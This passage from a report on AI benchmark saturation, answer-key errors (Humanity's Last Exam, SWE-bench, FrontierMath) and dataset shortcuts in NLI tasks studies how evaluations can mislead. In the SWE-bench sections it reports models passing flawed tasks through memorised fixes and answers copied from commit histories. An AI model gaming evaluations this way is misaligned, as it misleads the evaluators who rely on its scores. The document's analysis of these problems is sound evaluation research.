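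The index is thus a reasonable basis for saying that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, but a poor one for saying what proportion of benchmarks are saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, nonetheless applies both the formula and the bins to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. Akhtar and colleagues themselves caution that scores given by a judge, or ratings from head-to-head comparisons, need a different estimate of error.

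LiveBench shows another limitation. Its questions change regularly to prevent contamination. Its top five models were within 1.09 points of each other, which gives an S of 0.99, but they scored only about 79%. LiveBench was therefore not saturated by the 90% rule, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as probably stagnant. The index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it includes only the first of their two conditions. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling.

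### What the sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues drew their sample mainly from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks in these reports and kept the text-only ones with clear scoring, usable leaderboards and appearances in at least five reports. They then added others to have enough multilingual, templated and open-ended tests. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had an S of at least 0.9. Using the full *n* instead of its square root would reduce every benchmark's S, so it could only lower these counts. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends partly on the choice of the square root, and some of the 29 are stagnant.

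The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months. Akhtar and colleagues call this trend modest and not statistically significant. Even with 30 benchmarks in each age group, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, larger than the 11.6-point difference itself. Later in the paper, they nevertheless describe age as one of the two most consistent predictors and suggest that years of work on the same test gradually bring the top models' scores closer together. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that their data don't establish it.

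The figure for new benchmarks is more surprising than the trend. If more than two in five are already in the top bins when they are less than two years old, much of the loss of separation between models happens early. Some of these benchmarks may have had little room for scores to rise when they were released. The sample includes translations and corrected editions of MMLU and a version of GSM8K in Indian languages, and developers had already spent years improving models' scores on the originals.

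Larger test sets had lower saturation, which is partly why Akhtar and colleagues recommend them. But the formula for S includes the number of items, so the correlation is partly arithmetic. For the same scores of 92% and 90%, S is 0.98 with 100 items, 0.78 with 10,000 and 0.29 with 250,000. The recommendation is still sound, because more items give a more precise comparison, but the correlation isn't independent evidence for it. A better test would be to check whether the gaps between top models, in percentage points, are wider on larger benchmarks.

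The same problem affects a regression that predicted S from all the recorded properties together. Test-set size and age were its two most consistent predictors, but size was bound to predict S well. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation, though a close fit is easy to obtain with many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

Several common safeguards showed no benefit. The study found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and the paper rejects the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel make the stronger claim that private test sets have "no protective effect". But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated as often as the whole sample (48%), there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. So even if none had been, the difference in the share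 of saturated benchmarks would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The study gives no good reason to expect a large benefit from private test sets, but it can't rule one out.

The comparison of answer formats is stronger because the two groups of benchmarks were of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open ones. Switching from multiple choice to written answers may improve a test in other ways, but this result gives little reason to expect the test to last longer. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at an average of 33 months compared with 49. Citation counts had no significant relationship with saturation once the analysis allowed for age.

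Expert curation is the only design choice that the paper's abstract credits with making benchmarks more resistant to saturation. Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of comparable age, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, were still unsaturated after long exposure. This suggests that expert curation helps, but crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the paper acknowledges that age remains a confounding factor. Expert-written items may also last longer simply because they are harder. If so, their resistance depends on how far their difficulty exceeds the models' ability, and that gap has been shrinking quickly.

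### An earlier survey of flat curves

Ott and colleagues approached the problem in 2022 from the shape of progress over time, without any test of statistical separation. They used Papers With Code, a public collection of AI results, and followed the record score on each benchmark. For 654 benchmarks in language and vision there were at least five record results over at least a year. Some had more than one metric, which gave 1,079 curves. An algorithm that groups similar curves sorted them into three clusters:

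| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau (saturation or stagnation) | 378 | 35% |
| A flat stretch, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The shape of a plateau doesn't show whether a benchmark is saturated or only stagnant. Ott and colleagues measured each improvement as a share of the total gain between a benchmark's first and best results, so a curve that stopped at 60% can look the same as one that stopped at 99%. They accepted this limitation because nobody had worked out realistic ceilings for most benchmarks.

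The third cluster shows that a flat curve may still rise. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241 later rose sharply. Missing data may explain part of this, because steady progress looks like a standstill followed by a jump if several records are missing between two entries. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code had only about a third of all record results. The estimate is rough because only 14 papers in the sample contained a record result.

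Their data end in mid-2021, before today's language models, and cover many image benchmarks. The difference between their 35% with plateaus and the 48% in Akhtar and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that saturation has become more common.

### Lifetimes in 2025 and 2026

GLUE and SuperGLUE had already saturated within a year or so. *Dynatask* (2022) reports a similar lifetime for SQuAD, whereas the image benchmarks ImageNet and MNIST took several years to saturate. The tests that saturate within a year or so have since become more difficult.

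FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the clearest case of fast saturation. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. About 14 months after launch, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in June 2026 and reduced the tier to 43 problems. Dropping seven problems explains little of the increase, because the starting score would have been about 6% even if every problem solved at launch had stayed in the set.

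Calling the tier saturated because of one model's score applies the fixed-score definition. Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, whether the tier is saturated would depend on the next four models. If they scored far below the top model, the benchmark would still be useful for comparing them, even though it could no longer measure progress at the top.

ARC-AGI-2, the second puzzle set in the ARC series, appeared in 2025. By August 2026, the best score Agarwal and Jain found for it was 92.5%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark passed Krakauer's 90% mark in well under two years. This weakens the case that expert curation protects benchmarks from saturation, since ARC-AGI was one of the two resistant benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues gave as examples.

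Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have more room to rise. The gap and standard error that Akhtar and colleagues report imply that the best model in their data scored about 38% and the fifth about 26%. In August 2026 the best score in Agarwal and Jain's survey was 64.7%, from Claude Opus 5. That model was allowed to use tools, and the earlier models may not have been, which could explain part of the increase. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose over a longer period. GPT-4 had the best score, 38.8%, in the November 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark. Grok 4 scored 87.7% in Akhtar and colleagues' data, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1% in 2026.

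### Developers stop reporting the old tests

Agarwal and Jain collected published results for four leading models in August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They found no MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval or MBPP scores for any of them. The developers instead reported scores on harder tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Agarwal and Jain see this as consistent with saturation, but note that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or because the result would be bad for marketing. The marketing explanation is less convincing for MMLU, where leading models had already scored above 90%.

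Smaller developers still report scores on these saturated tests. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have put it third among the top five in Akhtar and colleagues' data, behind o3 at 99.2% and Grok 4 at 99.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Its MATH-500 score shows that it is competent at a certain kind of mathematics, but not how far it trails the leading models on other tests. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly distinguishes between using a saturated benchmark as a coarse filter, which may still work, and using it for a fine ranking.

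When leading developers drop a benchmark, its saturation also becomes harder to measure. The five best scores on a public leaderboard stop changing if nobody submits newer models. S is then calculated from older models, and it may stay low because the models that would have closed the gap are missing. Akhtar and colleagues list outdated leaderboards among the limitations of their study.

### When saturation means mastery

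Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. Such a benchmark can still be a sound test of that ability, but it is a poor way to find the best model, just as an ordinary driving test is a poor way to choose a racing driver.

On MATH-500, the first- and fifth-ranked models differ by one percentage point, or five problems out of 500. All five models may be able to solve nearly any problem of this type, with slips or faulty answer keys causing the few remaining errors. But Akhtar and colleagues record contamination as a known issue with MATH-500, so the models may have seen some of the problems in training. Both explanations fit the scores, and a more precise index wouldn't help to choose between them.

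A model that has mastered the task should do about as well on new problems of the same type and difficulty, while one that memorised the old problems should do worse. If most of the remaining errors are on faulty items, the models are already at the attainable ceiling. If the errors are concentrated in one topic, such as geometry, an average of 98% hides a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing results for separate skills for a similar reason.

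Another check is to make small changes to the test conditions, since mastery shouldn't depend on the exact wording of a question. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, which found that results become much less sensitive to minor changes as a benchmark approaches saturation. This is some evidence of mastery, but it could also happen if a model had memorised the answers thoroughly enough to recognise reworded questions, so a test with new problems is still needed.

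Success on a harder test supports the claim that a model has mastered an easier one, but failure doesn't refute it. A model that does well on FrontierMath probably didn't need to memorise competition problems to solve them. Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam but may still be good at competition mathematics, because the exam also requires expert knowledge in many other fields.

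## Wrong answer keys and the highest attainable score

Many answer keys contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would often score below 100%. Until somebody has checked the key, a plateau at 80% or 95% on a leaderboard could mean either that models have stopped improving or that they have reached the highest attainable score.

### What a few bad keys do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that is always right is marked wrong on those 50 and scores 95%. Two other models score 93% and 94%. If they are also marked wrong on all 50, the weaker one made 20 mistakes on the 950 sound items and the stronger one made 10. Their error rates on the sound items are about 2.1% and 1.05%, so the stronger model made half as many mistakes, although its score is only one percentage point higher.

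The faulty items also add noise to the comparison. By the formula for independent scores, the two models are 0.9 standard errors apart on all 1,000 items but 1.8 apart on the 950 sound ones. The item-by-item comparison that Miller recommends avoids this noise, because an item that both models fail doesn't affect the difference between them.

All this assumes that no model ever matches a wrong key. If *w* is the share of items with a wrong key, *q* is a model's accuracy on the sound items and *m* is the share of wrong keys it matches, its score is

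*s* = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wm*.

A model can match a wrong key by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author. If the 50 faulty items were four-option questions with essential information missing, random guessing would match a quarter of their keys, and the highest attainable score would rise from 95% to 96.25%.

A score well above the ceiling is suspicious. To score 97% on this benchmark, a model would have to match at least 20 of the 50 wrong keys. When there are many possible wrong answers, that is unlikely unless the key was in the model's training data or developers tuned the model until it reproduced the key's errors. The score may also be above the ceiling because the auditors were wrong about which items were faulty.

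### How auditors look for errors

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets. An algorithm called confident learning flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, and people then checked the flagged items. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Removing or correcting them didn't change the models' ranking. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked a subset of MMLU by hand, recorded the type of each error, and traced questions to their original sources where possible. Correcting the errors automatically proved difficult even when their types were known.

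In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models the questions from fifteen older benchmarks, using only a sample from the larger ones. They then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, removed the badly written ones and corrected errors in the answer keys. They aimed to produce "platinum" benchmarks on which a score of 100% is attainable.

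The share of bad questions varied widely between benchmarks. The researchers removed two of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, but 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, a benchmark about pictures. One of the removed VQA questions asked whether a baby had socks on, which the photograph didn't show. They estimated that 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had errors, and the leading models of the time scored about 95% on it.

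On most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad questions and wrong keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But the models also made real mistakes, and on most of the platinum versions, no model scored 100%. In one item, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method misses an error whenever every model agrees with the wrong key, so their counts are lower bounds. The method also skews the corrections, because auditors who start from models' failures mostly find wrong keys that lowered the models' scores and overlook those that raised them.

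### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Filtering for hard questions can also select ones with wrong keys. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) sent a question for *Humanity's Last Exam* to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, sent about 13,000 questions to reviewers and published 2,500. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model matched them, all 3,500 would have passed and made up about 27% of the questions sent to reviewers.

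The reviewers would have had to catch any wrong answers, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse found published research contradicting about 30% of the official answers and supporting about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed and that it is probably a solid.

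Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, responded with its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the answers to about 18% of them. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, so some of the dispute is about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and could not settle the remaining 689. One revised question concerns a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question uses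 the same model for both roles, so in theory the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The original key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between computations on a graphics chip.

They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision. The last two columns cover the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
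|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores on the whole exam rose by 8 to 12 points, but the ranking stayed the same. This rise is roughly a quarter of the rise on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the tested questions had changed. That is fewer than the 1,143 revisions would suggest, because many revisions affected only the worked solution, which evaluators don't use for scoring.

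After revision, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The difficulty filter would produce this pattern, since it would have excluded many of these questions as too easy if their answer keys had been correct. But the repair teams also saw models' answers, which may have biased some of the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, as Qwen3-Max gained less than most competing models.

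The third column of figures also tests the assumption that models never match a wrong key. Models scored 8% to 20% on the original versions of the revised questions, perhaps because some revisions only fixed notation and left a correct answer in place. If a quarter of the questions are faulty and a perfect model would still get credit for a fifth of them, the highest attainable score on the original exam is about 80%. Claude Opus 5's 64.7% with tools would then be about 15 points below the maximum instead of 35. The 689 unsettled questions could lower the maximum further.

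### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench turns real bug reports from open-source Python projects into tasks. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which passes only if it satisfies tests the model can't see. These tests are the answer key, and they can reject a fix that works. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

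In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous problems.

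The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found are 59.4% of the failed tasks it audited and 16.4% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Overly strict tests reject correct solutions, so an audit of failures finds far more tasks with such tests than a random sample would. The true share of flawed tasks in the full benchmark may be higher than 16.4%, since tests that are too lenient mostly occur among tasks that models pass, and OpenAI did not audit those.

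If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest attainable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean that the error rate on the other tasks fell from 10.4% to 3.2%. On that assumption, progress on the benchmark seemed to stall because the models had already solved nearly all of those other tasks.

But some models did pass tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. If a model scoring 80.9% got 31 of its passes from the 82 flawed tasks, its error rate on the sound ones would be about 11%, not 3.2%. A model with this score may therefore have nearly mastered the sound tasks or still fail a good number of them, depending on how many flawed tasks it passed.

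Contamination is a likely explanation for those passes. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it, information that appears in the release notes. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so a separate judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. These examples show that all three models had been exposed to some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

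### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and this review found 249 to be broken (34.1%). Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks and count every unflagged task as sound. They avoid the problem with the 59.4% figure, but they miss any flaws that the filter overlooked.

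The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is above the 70% ceiling that would apply if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Part of the explanation is that "broken" tasks include those with overly lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers 9.4%. If these tasks are not counted as impossible, the ceiling rises to about 77% by the agents' count or 75% by the engineers', still below 80.3%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that the auditors considered too strict, underspecified or misleading.

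Some of those tasks may have been just difficult, and a model might guess an unstated requirement correctly or have already seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after some models copied answers from the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models appear on these leaderboards, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. It also chose the filter and made the final decisions in the agent review. On the other hand, withdrawing its own recommendation after five months was embarrassing, and the engineers were harsher than its agents. A programmer who independently audited all of Pro reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This roughly matches OpenAI's count once the lenient tests are left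 out, though the source is less thorough.

### FrontierMath's corrected edition

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but this didn't keep errors out. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected edition of 12 June addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the breakdown:

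| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors in FrontierMath as "small but critical". After the corrections, all models scored higher and their rankings stayed similar, much as on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the highest score on the corrected edition at its release.

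Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. If all 19 corrected or removed problems had originally been impossible to get right, the highest attainable score on the old Tier 4 was 31 out of 50, or 62%. Even a model as capable as Fable 5 would then have levelled off at or below 62%, and the leaderboard would have looked as if models had stopped improving.

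## How dataset artefacts arise and how trained models use them

A model can score higher on a benchmark by using dataset artefacts, even when the answer key is perfect. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### How a sentence gives away its label

An NLI item consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 such items. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis for each label.

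*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a premise in which a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the neutral hypothesis, the woman sells the sticks to help support her family, and in the contradictory one, she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

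Each sentence contains a clue to its label. The entailment leaves out details such as the people's sex, the neutral sentence adds a purpose, and the contradiction uses "not". Workers used these quick methods repeatedly. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, as they included an example premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

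Gururangan and colleagues measured the association with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class))].

PMI is zero if a word is as common in a class as its overall frequency would predict. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs 1,000 times, 900 of them in contradictions and 50 in each of the other classes. Its PMI with contradiction is log(0.9/0.333), or 0.99 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would have a higher PMI of 1.10. To prevent this, the researchers added 100 to every count. The common word's PMI then falls only to about 0.84, while the rare word's falls almost to zero.

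In SNLI, words such as "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, since a sleeping person can't be doing most of the things people do in photographs. "Cat" was too, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was another clue, as half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral. Each word alone was a weak clue, as none of the five most strongly associated with contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

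To measure how well the clues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. This kind of partial-input baseline is usually called a "hypothesis-only baseline" in NLI. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

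They then called the test items that fastText got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and tested three leading NLI models of the time on both groups. The MultiNLI figures below are for the test set that matches the training data in genre.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
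| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to the easy items, but 67% of the SNLI items were easy, so the 72% or so of DIIN's correct answers that came from them is only slightly more than their share. The drop in accuracy of about 21 points between easy and hard items is better evidence that the models relied on artefacts, though it may have other causes. Hard items may be more difficult for people too, and items with wrong labels tend to be among them, because the clues in the hypothesis point to the label that the item should have had. DIIN also got 72.7% of the hard items right, so it must have learned a good deal that fastText had not.

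### Ten datasets without their premises

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypothesis. They report test-set results for every dataset except MultiNLI, for which they use one of its development sets.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
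|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six datasets and equalled it on four, where it gave every item in a dataset the same label. Those four are the smallest, so the network may have had too few examples to learn their clues. One of them, SICK, does have artefacts, according to earlier work cited by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that negation and other simple word features predicted its labels well. A hypothesis-only score no better than the baseline is therefore weak evidence that a dataset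 is free of artefacts.

Relative to the score from always guessing the most common label, the gains are largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people were asked to write the hypotheses, but other ways of producing hypotheses also left patterns. Each FN+ hypothesis is a premise with one word replaced by a possible paraphrase, and bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the second.

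On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published result from models that had seen the premises, which was 80.6%. Many SPR hypotheses are statements like "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without reading a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias because the network is using facts about the world, but it is still marked correct without inferring anything from the premise.

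### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A good hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains clues, but a model that also sees the premise may not use them. A more direct test is to build items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for a shortcut that needs both sentences, which is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The shortcut works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails for the same hypothesis if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

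Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage this shortcut. Of the 392,702 training items, the shortcut gives the correct label for 2,158 and the wrong label for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut that treats such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 test items generated from templates. In one third of the items, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. In another third, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced"). In the rest, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept"). The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the items, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in the other half.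 The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The HANS figures are averages over the three types of item.

| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS was about 55%, close to chance, because it answered "entailment" nearly every time, as its separate scores on entailed and non-entailed items show. People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors did not show the same bias towards "entailment". Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowdworkers scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on the others, after McCoy and colleagues had excluded those who failed simple control questions.

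The researchers then added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS. Its accuracy on the MultiNLI test set barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI accuracy therefore could not show whether a model was using the overlap shortcut.

The extra training did not always teach BERT the general rule. In another run, the researchers left out examples where a passive premise entailed the hypothesis, but kept those where it did not. BERT then got 0% on the type they had left out. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

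### An argument test that BERT nearly passed

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task contains a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The alternative, that they all do, would support the opposite claim.

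Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. This score was suspicious because the items require knowledge about things like search engines and monopolies that the task does not supply.

Niven and Kao looked for words that appeared in only one of an item's two warrants. "Not" was one such word in 64% of all items, and the warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those items. In the test set, that figure was only 52%, so "not" can't explain much of BERT's score by itself. But when they trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, its best run reached 71%.

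They attributed the other six points to the best-run gains from showing BERT the reason (four points) or the claim (two). Adding these gains is unreliable because it compares the luckiest runs from different experiments. In the median run, adding the reason lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.4%, and adding the claim instead lowered it to 50.3%.

Niven and Kao's balanced test set is much stronger evidence. For each item, they added a second with the opposite claim but the same reason and the same two warrants, which made the other warrant correct. Any rule based only on the warrants gets exactly one item in each pair right, so it scores 50%. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its median to about 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is fair for a model trained on 1,210 items in which word patterns predicted the right answer, but the result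 doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data.

The dataset's builders had missed the problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes adding similar but opposite versions of examples to the training data, after which neural models did no better than guessing. The builders took this as a sign that the task could not be solved from words and phrases alone. Given Niven and Kao's results, it is more likely that the additions had balanced out the word patterns the models were learning.

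### Why training favours shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. The researchers wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training data marked that as the intended rule. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, so it had learned location.

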